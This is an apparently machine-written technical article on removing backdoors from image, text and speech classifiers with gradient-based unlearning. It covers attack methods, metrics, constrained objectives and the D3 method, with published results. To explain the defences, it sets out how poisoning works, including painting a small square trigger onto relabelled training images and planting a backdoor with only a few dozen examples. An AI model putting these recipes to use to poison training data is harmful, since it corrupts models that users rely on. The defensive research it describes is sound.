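# Removing a backdoor by gradient descent while keeping clean accuracy

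## Backdoored models and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned association between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and an output that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger, in which case it produces the attacker's output. Removing a backdoor means changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the trigger no longer affects the output but the model keeps its ordinary performance. Researchers also call this purification, patching, repair or unlearning. Most of their work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

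*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways a backdoored model can reach its user. In one, the user pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the finished weights if the network scores well enough on images held back for testing. In the other, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. Testing on held-back images doesn't reveal the backdoor in either case, because none of those images carries the trigger. On handwritten digits, the single-target backdoored networks had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, while at least 99.9% of triggered digits received the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

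An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an attacker who runs outsourced training from a weaker one who can only add bad examples to the training data. It also cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties, so the opportunity for attack is common.

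### How ordinary training builds a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and aeroplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the training images, paints a 3 × 3 white square in the same corner of each, covering nine of the 1,024 pixels, changes every label to "aeroplane" and puts the images back. Anyone who then trains a classifier on this collection in the usual way, without knowing about the changes, will get a backdoored one, with the square as the trigger and "aeroplane" as the target label.

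Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded labels. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the recorded label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss on a set of examples is the average of their individual losses.

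The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way:

θ := θ − η · gradient

Here θ stands for the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the gradient's entry for a weight is 2 and η is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.02. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, normally computing the gradient on a small random batch of examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from the weights of an already trained model and uses other data, usually far less of it.

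Gradient descent applies the same update rule whether a label is true or false. An image of a ship with a white square and the label "aeroplane" produces a high loss until the model assigns "aeroplane" a high probability, and the square is the only feature that all 5,000 altered images share. Training therefore lowers both the clean loss, measured on clean images with their true labels, and the backdoor loss, measured on triggered images with the target label. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, but three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present. The location of a backdoor can therefore vary between networks, and a defender cannot count on finding a separate part to remove.

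In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained almost exactly the classifier of this example, with 10% of the images poisoned and one target class. It got 91.32% of clean test images right and gave the target label to 95.03% of triggered ones. In *BackdoorBench*, a large shared test bed for backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached 93.65% by training the same network design normally on clean data. A user would need both accuracy figures to notice the difference of about two points, and one who wanted 90% would have accepted the backdoored model.

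### Other triggers

Researchers now call the white-square attack BadNets, after the 2017 paper. Later attackers made the trigger harder to see, which matters because some removal methods work only if the trigger has a particular form.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the Blended attack, in which the trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the whole image. If x is the original image and k is the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version), the poisoned image is α·k + (1 − α)·x. The attacker keeps α small in the training data, where someone might notice the pattern, and can raise it later when using the backdoor. The paper also shows that a few poisoned images may be enough. In a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 photographs, 57 that carried a certain pair of purple sunglasses produced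 a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, smooths them into a displacement for every pixel, and applies the same slight warp to each poisoned image. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine, compared with less than 9% of the altered images for each of four older triggers. The attacker must control training, because the method also trains on images with other warps and their correct labels to make the backdoor specific to one warp. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had 94.15% clean accuracy and assigned the target label to 99.55% of warped images.

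In text, the simplest trigger is a rare token such as "cf" inserted into a sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses sentence structure instead. A paraphrasing model rewrites each poisoned example to open with a subordinate clause. For example, a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The new sentence keeps the meaning and contains no odd word for a defender to find, but a sentiment classifier with this backdoor labels it positive. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses both kinds of trigger as test attacks, placing them in 10% of the training examples from outside the target class. Models that generate text can also have backdoors, where the trigger produces a whole behaviour instead of a target label.

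### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from classes other than the target class that receive the target label. ASR excludes images of the target class because the target label is correct for them, so receiving it doesn't show that the backdoor worked. Triggered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. No image can receive both its true label and a false target label, so ASR and triggered accuracy add up to at most 100%.

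They often add up to much less. Take ten invented test images, each with the white square, and two invented attempts at removal.

| True class | Before removal | After repair A | After repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Aeroplane | Truck | Car |
| Bird | Aeroplane | Frog | Aeroplane |
| Cat | Aeroplane | Frog | Cat |
| Cat | Aeroplane | Cat | Dog |
| Deer | Aeroplane | Frog | Deer |
| Dog | Aeroplane | Frog | Dog |
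| Frog | Aeroplane | Frog | Frog |
| Horse | Aeroplane | Frog | Horse |
| Ship | Aeroplane | Aeroplane | Ship |
| Truck | Aeroplane | Truck | Truck |
| **ASR** | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| **Triggered accuracy** | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The two repairs do equally well on ASR, but after repair A the square still makes the model misclassify most images, now as "frog". This is trigger shifting, in which the trigger stops producing the target label and produces another wrong label instead. An attacker who wanted the model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign may not care much if the model classifies it as a warning sign instead.

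Real removals do fall this far short. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* tests fine-pruning, an older method that deletes neurons which stay quiet on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, on a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor used a different trigger for each image. ASR fell to 0.04%, but triggered accuracy was only 44.54%. Against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, fine-pruning left an ASR of 3.94% and a triggered accuracy of 2.38%. The repaired model got only 53.84% of clean images right, and nobody should expect it to do better with the trigger than without, but its triggered accuracy was still about 51 points below its clean accuracy.

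Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall, averaged over many attacks and defences, grows with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through traffic signs (43) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that more candidate labels make the right one harder to recover. Weaker classifiers on the datasets with more classes probably explain some of the increase, but not all of it, because normally trained networks are more accurate on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, yet the shortfall is larger on the traffic signs. Many researchers combine ASR and clean accuracy into one score that omits recovery.

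### What the defender holds

A defender always has the weights of the suspect model. What else is to hand decides which methods are open.

A defender is in the best position with a set of flagged triggered examples. A defender who still has the poisoned training set can run a detection method on it to find images that produce unusual activity inside the network or whose loss drops suspiciously early in training. If this finds some of the 5,000 images with the white square, the defender can compute the backdoor loss directly and estimate the ASR. The method will miss some poisoned images and flag some clean ones.

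Without flagged examples, the defender may be able to estimate the trigger from the model itself by searching for an input pattern that pushes many different images towards one label. Researchers call this trigger inversion or trigger synthesis. With a good estimate, the defender can add the trigger to clean images and keep their true labels, which produces correctly labelled triggered examples. But the estimate depends on a guess about what form triggers take. Nguyen and Tran chose warping as their trigger partly because the defences of the time assumed that triggers were patches, which can't reproduce a warp.

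In the most restricted case, which most removal research assumes, the defender has only a small set of clean examples and knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, note that the examples might come from a trusted supplier, a generative model, a web search, or a cleaned part of the old training data. The clean set is usually 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, but Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, used as few as 100.

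This last defender can also judge only part of the result. They can easily measure clean accuracy with clean images, but they can't measure ASR or triggered accuracy without the trigger. The ASR figures in the literature come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and therefore knew the trigger.

### Retraining as the ideal

If the defender could remove every poisoned image and retrain from scratch with the same recipe, the result would be a never-poisoned twin of the backdoored model. The twin would have full clean accuracy, and the white square would affect its predictions no more than any other nine pixels. A removal method should aim for a model that behaves like this twin.

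Usually the defender cannot train a clean model. Someone who downloaded a model may never have seen its training data. Someone who has the data must find nearly all the poisoned examples, since the 57 pairs of sunglasses among some 600,000 photographs suggest that even a few can be enough to plant a backdoor. The defender's clean examples cannot replace the full training data, because Wei and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both define the problem so that this set is too small to train a good model from scratch.

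Training the twin can also take more computation than a defender has. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training can take weeks on many processors, and Qi and colleagues pointed to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, as something most people could not train at all. But a CIFAR-10 classifier takes so little computation that researchers can train the twin as a control and check how close a removal method comes to it.

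## The objective: forget the trigger, keep the task

Gradient descent can only minimise a single number, so a defender has to combine removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy in one objective. Wei and colleagues write the ideal objective as follows:

minimise over θ: average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − average of ℓ(f_θ(x + Δ), ŷ)

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is the true label of an image x. The trigger is Δ, so x + Δ is the same image with the white square painted on. The target label is ŷ, which is "aeroplane" in the running example. The loss on one example is ℓ, usually cross-entropy, and both averages run over the defender's clean images. The first average is the clean loss and the second is the backdoor loss.

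Training on the poisoned data lowered both the clean loss and the trigger loss, and removal reverses the sign of the trigger loss. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu et al., 2022) derives the same objective for text classifiers in this way. The defender knows neither Δ nor ŷ, so it uses estimates of both from trigger inversion. With these estimates, the ASR fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. The objective can therefore work without the true trigger, but the result depends on how good the estimates are.

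### Three forgetting terms

In the objective above, the clean loss is the retention term, which protects clean performance. The forgetting term, which removes the backdoor, is the backdoor loss with a minus sign, so minimising this term raises the loss on the target label.

A defender can instead train the model to predict the true label on triggered inputs. The forgetting term is then the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + Δ), y), with y in place of ŷ and no minus sign.

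Another option is to penalise differences between the model's predictions with and without the trigger. If p_k is the probability of class k for the clean image and q_k its probability for the triggered one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the sum over all classes of p_k · ln(p_k / q_k). It is zero when p and q are identical. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* adds the divergence of p from q, which makes the penalty symmetric in the two predictions.

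A hypothetical three-class model shows how the terms differ. For a clean picture of a ship, it outputs probabilities of 0.90 for ship, 0.05 for aeroplane and 0.05 for frog. The table lists three possible outputs for the same picture with the white square added.

| Output for the triggered ship | Loss on "aeroplane" (to be raised) | Loss on "ship" (to be lowered) | Two-way KL divergence (to be lowered) |
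|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor intact: aeroplane 0.98, ship 0.01, frog 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 6.84 |
| Trigger shifted: frog 0.98, ship 0.01, aeroplane 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 6.84 |
| Trigger without effect: ship 0.90, aeroplane 0.05, frog 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

The shifted trigger is a better result than a trigger with no effect when judged by the loss on "aeroplane" alone, but it is no improvement by the other two terms.

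The gradient of cross-entropy explains the difference. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the target label's probability, the derivative of the target-label loss is p − 1 with respect to the target's logit. With respect to any other logit, it is that class's probability. Raising the loss therefore lowers the target's logit and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the classifier gives a triggered ship a probability of 0.03 for frog and 0.01 for ship, the frog logit rises three times as fast as the ship logit. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so an objective that subtracts it has no natural stopping point.

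The true-label term has a lower limit of zero and specifies which class should gain the probability that "aeroplane" loses. It also doesn't contain the target label ŷ, so a defender can use it without knowing that label. Zeng and colleagues use the loss on the correct label both to search for a trigger and to train the model to resist it. They treat earlier methods, which first estimate a trigger and then unlearn it, as a special case that solves the two problems separately.

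The prediction-difference term needs no labels, and it doesn't penalise the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model mistakes a clean ship for a frog, it can make the same mistake when the square is present without increasing this term. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most ε guarantees that the trigger changes the probability of any class by at most √(ε/2), which is ten percentage points for ε = 0.02. This guarantee covers only the inputs and triggers for which the divergence is at most ε, and training minimises an average over the ones available. A model that gave every image the same probabilities would also have a difference of zero, so this term is useless without a retention term.

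The never-poisoned twin would do well on the last two terms. Its loss on "aeroplane" for a triggered ship would be high but finite, about the same as for a clean ship. A defender who raises the target-label loss could sensibly stop at that level, which would be 3.00 in the table.

### Combining forgetting and retention

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

minimise clean loss + w · forgetting term

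The weight w sets how much forgetting counts relative to retention. Wei and colleagues' ideal objective has w = 1. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* sums four terms, with three adjustable weights: the clean loss, the difference in predictions on the two inputs, the difference in the network's internal representations of them, and the squared distance of the network's weights from their poisoned values.

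A weighted sum is easy to minimise, but a defender can't tell from a weight such as w = 0.3 how much clean accuracy the repaired model will lose. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove the effect of chosen training examples from a model, have the same problem. Their "forget set" corresponds to the triggered examples and their "retain set" to the clean data, so their objectives also apply to backdoor removal, though their results may not. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) notes that the best weights vary with the dataset, the model and the share of the data to be forgotten.

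The defender can set a limit on one loss instead. The first possibility is to forget as much as possible within a budget for the clean loss:

minimise forgetting term, subject to clean loss ≤ ε

In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) use this form for language models and set ε a fixed percentage above the starting model's loss. If the clean loss starts at 0.20 and the defender accepts a 10% rise, ε is 0.22. They argue that the starting model already performs well, so holding its loss roughly steady is enough. Pushing the loss lower risks overfitting to the retained examples and interferes with forgetting when the two gradients conflict. This argument seems at least as strong for backdoors, where the defender may have only a few hundred clean images.

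*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) uses a stricter budget. It raises the loss on the forget set while holding the retain loss exactly at its starting value, but only for retained examples that have little in common with the forget set. Wei and colleagues also keep the clean loss below ε, but because they don't know the trigger, they maximise the distance from the poisoned weights instead of using a forgetting term.

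The other possibility puts the limit on the backdoor:

minimise clean loss, subject to backdoor loss ≥ τ

Choi and colleagues use this form, aiming to forget just enough. With ten classes, a model that guesses evenly gives the target label a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.30, so a defender might set the threshold τ to 2.30. But τ applies to the average loss, and a few triggered images with very large losses can raise the average above 2.30 while the model still gives most of the others the target label.

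A defender who has neither triggered examples nor a good estimate of the trigger can check ε but not τ. This should largely determine which of the two forms the defender uses.

### The multiplier as an exchange rate

Gradient descent has no built-in way to respect a limit. The usual solution is to charge for breaking it. For a budget on the clean loss, this gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

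forgetting term + λ · (clean loss − ε)

The number λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Entesari and colleagues alternate between two updates. They take a gradient step on the weights to lower the whole expression, and then they adjust the multiplier:

λ := max(0, λ + η · (clean loss − ε))

If the clean loss is over budget, λ rises and the next steps do more to protect clean performance. If it is under budget, λ falls, and if λ reaches zero, the steps go entirely towards forgetting. Each step still descends a weighted sum of the two losses, but the algorithm sets the weighting and the defender chooses only ε.

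At the solution, λ is the rate at which the forgetting term falls as the clean-loss budget rises. If λ is 5, raising the budget by 0.01 lowers the forgetting term by about 0.05. If λ is zero, the budget isn't restricting the solution, and raising it wouldn't lower the forgetting term further.

When the limit is on the backdoor loss instead, the multiplier measures how much the clean loss rises for one more unit of backdoor loss. Choi and colleagues raise their multiplier while the loss on the forget set is below τ and lower it once the loss is above. When the multiplier reaches zero, they stop the forgetting update and train only for retention. They also added this control to several other unlearning methods and tested them on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model must forget facts about invented authors. The models kept more of their general usefulness, which suggests that the original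 methods caused more forgetting than necessary, although nobody has shown that backdoor removal would benefit as much.

### The Pareto frontier

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) defines a model as Pareto-optimal if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto frontier is the set of results these models achieve. For backdoor removal, researchers usually report it in terms of attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but gradient descent optimizes the corresponding losses.

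A defender can trace the frontier by minimising the weighted sum for several values of w and recording the two losses each time. Each exact minimum with positive weights on both terms lies on the frontier, because any model that was better on one loss and no worse on the other would have a lower weighted sum.

The converse is false, because some points on the frontier may not minimise any weighted sum. Take three invented models:

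| Model | Rise in clean loss | Backdoor remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, since none is better than another on both measures. If the clean loss has a weight of v and the backdoor has a weight of 1 − v, the weighted sum is 1 − v for model A, 0.6 for model B and v for model C. Either v or 1 − v is always at most 0.5, so A or C always has a lower sum than B. But a limit of 0.7 on the rise in clean loss rules out C and makes B the best choice.

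On a graph with the two losses as axes, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it just touches the set of achievable results. If the frontier curves towards the origin, changing the line's slope makes it touch every point in turn. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the frontier bulges away from the origin, as it does at B, the line touches only the two ends. The theorem that guarantees a set of weights for every point does not apply without convexity, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives an example in which no weights recover part of the frontier.

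Stating the problem with a limit does not solve this by itself. In a blog post on tuning combined losses, Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova tested several algorithms on a small problem with a frontier of the awkward shape. When they worked out the multiplier in advance and kept it fixed, they were again minimising a weighted sum, and some runs ended up violating the limit. Updating the multiplier during training made the solution oscillate. The multiplier grew while the limit was violated and was still large when the solution came back within the limit, so the weights overshot. A damping term that John Platt and Alan Barr proposed in 1988 stopped the oscillation and let the solution settle. Choi and colleagues add a penalty on the squared shortfall, which similarly keeps the multiplier from moving too far at once.

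It is less clear how often this matters for backdoors. Hu and colleagues proved for a class of linear networks that weighted sums generally miss part of the frontier, especially the balanced solutions. They also point out that in a wide enough network every task can reach its best loss at once, so the frontier shrinks to a single point that any weighting of the losses will reach. Modern image classifiers are large, and the never-poisoned twin suggests that a model can classify accurately while ignoring a white square. A defender who starts from the poisoned model with a small clean set may still face a trade-off among the models that training can reach from there.

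### What removal costs near the poisoned weights

How much clean performance a removal must sacrifice depends on how the same weight changes affect the forget and retain losses. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest rise in the retain loss when a single small step must raise the forget loss by a chosen amount. This minimum depends on the angle between the gradients of the two losses. If the defender demands 60% of the largest rise in the forget loss that a step of that length could produce, the retain loss must also rise when the cosine of the angle exceeds 0.8, which means the gradients are less than about 37° apart.

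Their calculation uses only slopes. In a fully trained model, the slope of the clean loss is close to zero, so a small first step in any direction barely changes the loss. Over a longer distance, the increase in loss comes from the curvature, which is how quickly the slope grows as the weights move.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the defender can change only two weights, by amounts a and b. Near the poisoned weights, the clean loss rises by

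(4a² + 0.1b²) / 2

The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so the clean task is forty times as sensitive to the first. The trigger's margin is the logit of "aeroplane" minus the logit of the true class on a triggered image. Let it be

3 − a − b

The trigger works as long as the margin is above zero. The margin is more convenient than the backdoor loss because it has a clear slope at the poisoned weights, where gradient descent starts. The backdoor loss is almost flat there because the target label already has a probability close to 1.

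Removing the backdoor requires a + b = 3. Changing either weight reduces the margin at the same rate, so a defender who followed only the slope of the margin would change both equally, with a = b = 1.5, and the clean loss would rise by 4.61.

To find the removal that raises clean loss the least, let ν be the multiplier, here the rise in clean loss per unit of margin removed. At the minimum, this rate must be the same for both weights, because otherwise the defender could reduce the clean loss by shifting some of the change from one weight to the other. The rate is 4a for the first weight and 0.1b for the second. Setting both equal to ν gives a = ν/4 and b = 10ν. These must add up to 3, so ν is 0.293, a is 0.07 and b is 2.93. The clean loss rises by 0.44, less than a tenth of the rise from the equal step.

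If the defender instead fixes the rate in advance and minimises the weighted sum, different rates trace out the frontier:

| Clean loss accepted per unit of margin | a | b | Margin left | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.146 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.293 | 0.07 | 2.93 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 5.00 | −2.13 | 1.28 |

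This frontier is convex, so a weighted sum can reach all of it. Removing half the margin incurs a penalty of only 0.11, a quarter of the penalty for removing all of it, because the penalty grows with the square of the margin removed. But the target label is then still about 4.5 times as probable as the true one, and the attack still succeeds on this image. In the last row, the defender has set the rate too high, and the penalty is almost three times what was necessary. A limit on the backdoor would have ended the forgetting at the row above, where the trigger had already stopped working.

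The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let d be the list of changes to the weights and H the matrix of curvatures of the clean loss, known as the Hessian. Let g be the list of rates at which each weight reduces the margin, and c the amount of margin to remove. The problem is to minimise ½ dᵀHd subject to gᵀd = c. The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative of ½ dᵀHd − ν(gᵀd − c) to zero gives Hd = νg, so d = νH⁻¹g.
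2. Putting this into gᵀd = c gives ν = c / (gᵀH⁻¹g).
3. The cost ½ dᵀHd is therefore ½ ν² gᵀH⁻¹g, which equals **c² / (2 gᵀH⁻¹g)**.

In the example, gᵀH⁻¹g is 1/4 + 1/0.1 = 10.25, and 9 / 20.5 is 0.44.

The formula generalises one from network pruning, where researchers delete weights to make a network smaller. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the full set of second derivatives to decide which weights to remove. The smallest increase in loss from setting a single weight w to zero, with all the others adjusted to compensate, is w² divided by twice the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹. *Thanos* (2025) derives this in the same way, with a Lagrange multiplier.

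*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats the gain in forgetting as linear and the harm to retention as quadratic, which gives the step H⁻¹g. Here H is a curvature matrix that measures how far the model's outputs on the retain set move from the original ones. On TOFU, a single step improved on earlier methods in both forgetting and usefulness. The step is hard to compute because H is so large. For a network with ten million weights, it has 10¹⁴ entries, so the method approximates it. The method also adds a small constant along the diagonal because the matrix is often nearly impossible to invert.

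If we change one number in the example so that both curvatures are 4, gᵀH⁻¹g falls to 0.5 and full removal raises the clean loss by 9 instead of 0.44, although the trigger is as strong as before. The increase depends on whether the trigger relies on weights that the clean task also needs. If a backdoor depends mostly on weights that matter little for clean images, removing it increases the clean loss only slightly, provided that the method can find those weights.

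The example holds only near the poisoned weights. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) found that quadratics fitted the retain and forget losses well in most iterations when unlearning with Phi-1.5, a small language model. But each quadratic described the losses around only one training step, and a single quadratic may fit badly over the whole distance. The larger figures above are already implausible, because a ten-class model that gave every class equal probability would have a clean loss of only 2.30. There may also be a model further away, such as the never-poisoned twin, with no backdoor and no rise in clean loss.

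The same rise in clean loss can have different effects on clean accuracy. If the probability of the true class fell from 0.90 to 0.58 on every clean image, the loss would rise by 0.44 and the model would still classify every image correctly. If the probability instead fell from 0.90 to 0.011 on one image in ten and stayed the same on the rest, the loss would rise by the same amount, but accuracy would drop by ten percentage points.

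## Fine-tuning on clean data alone

A defender who has only clean images can compute the clean loss but not the backdoor loss. The simplest response is to leave out the forgetting term and minimise the clean loss from the poisoned weights, in the hope that this also removes the backdoor. Researchers call this plain, or vanilla, fine-tuning. It doesn't require guessing the trigger, and it sometimes works very well. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 models from BackdoorBench on 2,500 clean images, the ASR of BadNets fell from 95.03% to 1.48%, but the ASR of Blended fell only from 99.92% to 96.11%.

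### Why the backdoor can survive

The poisoned model already fits clean images, so the clean loss has a small gradient. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "ship" for a clean image of a ship, the derivative of the loss with respect to the "ship" logit is only −0.01, and the weight gradients are small as well.

None of the defender's images contains the trigger, a white square, so the clean loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the square is present. Suppose one neuron is active only when the square appears. Its output is zero on clean images, so the weights that pass this output to the next layer have a gradient of exactly zero. Fine-tuning can disturb the backdoor only through weights that also affect clean images.

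In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor on 5% of the clean training images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. The weights of most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer hardly changed in size. The gradients were small for all these neurons, and were no larger for the ones most involved in the backdoor, as measured by how strongly the trigger affected their activity.

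The result of clean fine-tuning can change if the clean data happens to contain the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers this case with speech models whose trigger is one person's voice. It reports that clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, with any of three datasets. In Qwen2.5-3B, recordings unrelated to the attack lowered the average attack success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. A dataset closer to the attack removed the backdoor triggered by the actor Dev Patel's voice whether or not it included his recordings, but it removed the one triggered by Naomi Watts's voice only when it included hers. Her recordings were in effect triggered examples with correct labels, which most defenders don't have.

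### Past the fine-tuned weights

Wei and colleagues asked what lies beyond the point where fine-tuning stops. They took PreAct-ResNet18, a common image classifier, with four different backdoors: BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware, which generates a different trigger for each image, and SSBA, which also varies the trigger by image. They fine-tuned each model on all the clean images available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line through the poisoned weights θ_init and the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

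θ_t = θ_init + t · (θ_ft − θ_init)

The researchers measured both losses along the straight line that runs from the poisoned model's weights (t = 0) through the fine-tuned model's weights (t = 1) and beyond. At t = 2, every weight has moved twice as far from its poisoned value as fine-tuning moved it.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Just beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, while the clean loss barely changed. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the model in a useful direction but stopped too early, because the clean loss was already low.

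Wei and colleagues turned this observation into a method called Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3. Its objective replaces the missing forgetting term with distance:

maximise over θ: d(θ, θ_init), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

With few clean images, a model trained on this objective can overfit as it moves far from its starting weights, so D3 measures the distance only in selected layers. The experiments used the linear layers, which in PreAct-ResNet18 means only the final layer that turns features into logits. Multiplying all the weights in that layer by ten would also increase the distance, but it would multiply the logits by ten and leave the predicted class the same. D3 prevents this by holding the layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, at its original value.

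Checking the clean loss over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so D3 replaces the limit with a hinge penalty:

minimise over θ: −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε)

The subscript s marks the selected layers. While the clean loss is above ε, a gradient step both lowers it and increases the distance. Once the clean loss is below ε, the penalty and its gradient are zero, and the step only increases the distance. After each step, D3 rescales the selected weights to their original norm. Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the true label.

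The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, for their tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned training data and 2,500 clean images. Low Frequency is an attack whose trigger leaves few traces in the image's frequency spectrum.

| Attack | Poisoned model | Plain fine-tuning | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 90.77 / 0.74 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.78 / 96.11 | 92.29 / 0.22 |
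| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / 17.10 | 93.31 / 0.04 |
| Low Frequency | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.37 / 78.44 | 92.37 / 1.31 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 93.12 / 1.72 | 92.96 / 0.06 |

D3 removed all five backdoors and lost at most 1.2 points of clean accuracy. It also worked with 2,500 artificial images in place of real ones. The apparent gains in accuracy on WaNet and Input-aware come mostly from BackdoorBench's training schedules for these attacks, according to *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026). The schedules never lower the learning rate, so the poisoned models start out less accurate than they could be.

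These tests measured D3 by clean accuracy, ASR and a combination of the two, so the results don't rule out trigger shifting. But for BadNets, a plot of the repaired network's internal features shows triggered images back among their original classes.

The results depend on the settings more than the table shows. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased the ASR of Blended from 0.22% to 23.36%, although in theory raising λ doesn't change the solution once λ exceeds the multiplier of the constrained problem. The discrepancy probably arises because the optimisation is short and noisy. Clean accuracy rose from 92.29% to 92.78%, so a defender who could see only clean accuracy would have preferred the worse setting.

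### Does distance remove a backdoor?

Wei and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the rise in backdoor loss. They assume that training has brought the backdoor loss to a local minimum at the poisoned weights, where its gradient is zero. If d = θ_ft − θ_init and H is the Hessian of the backdoor loss at θ_init, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

backdoor loss at θ_t − backdoor loss at θ_init ≈ (t² / 2) · dᵀHd

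At a local minimum, H is positive semi-definite, so dᵀHd is never negative for any direction d. The paper concludes that the backdoor loss grows with the square of the distance.

But dᵀHd can be zero when H is positive semi-definite, and in such a flat direction the approximation predicts no rise in loss at any distance. A large network has many flat directions. Rescaling the last layer is close to one, which is why D3 needs its projection. The same expansion applies to the clean loss, which is also near a minimum at the poisoned weights, so distance alone gives no reason to expect the backdoor to fail before the clean task does.

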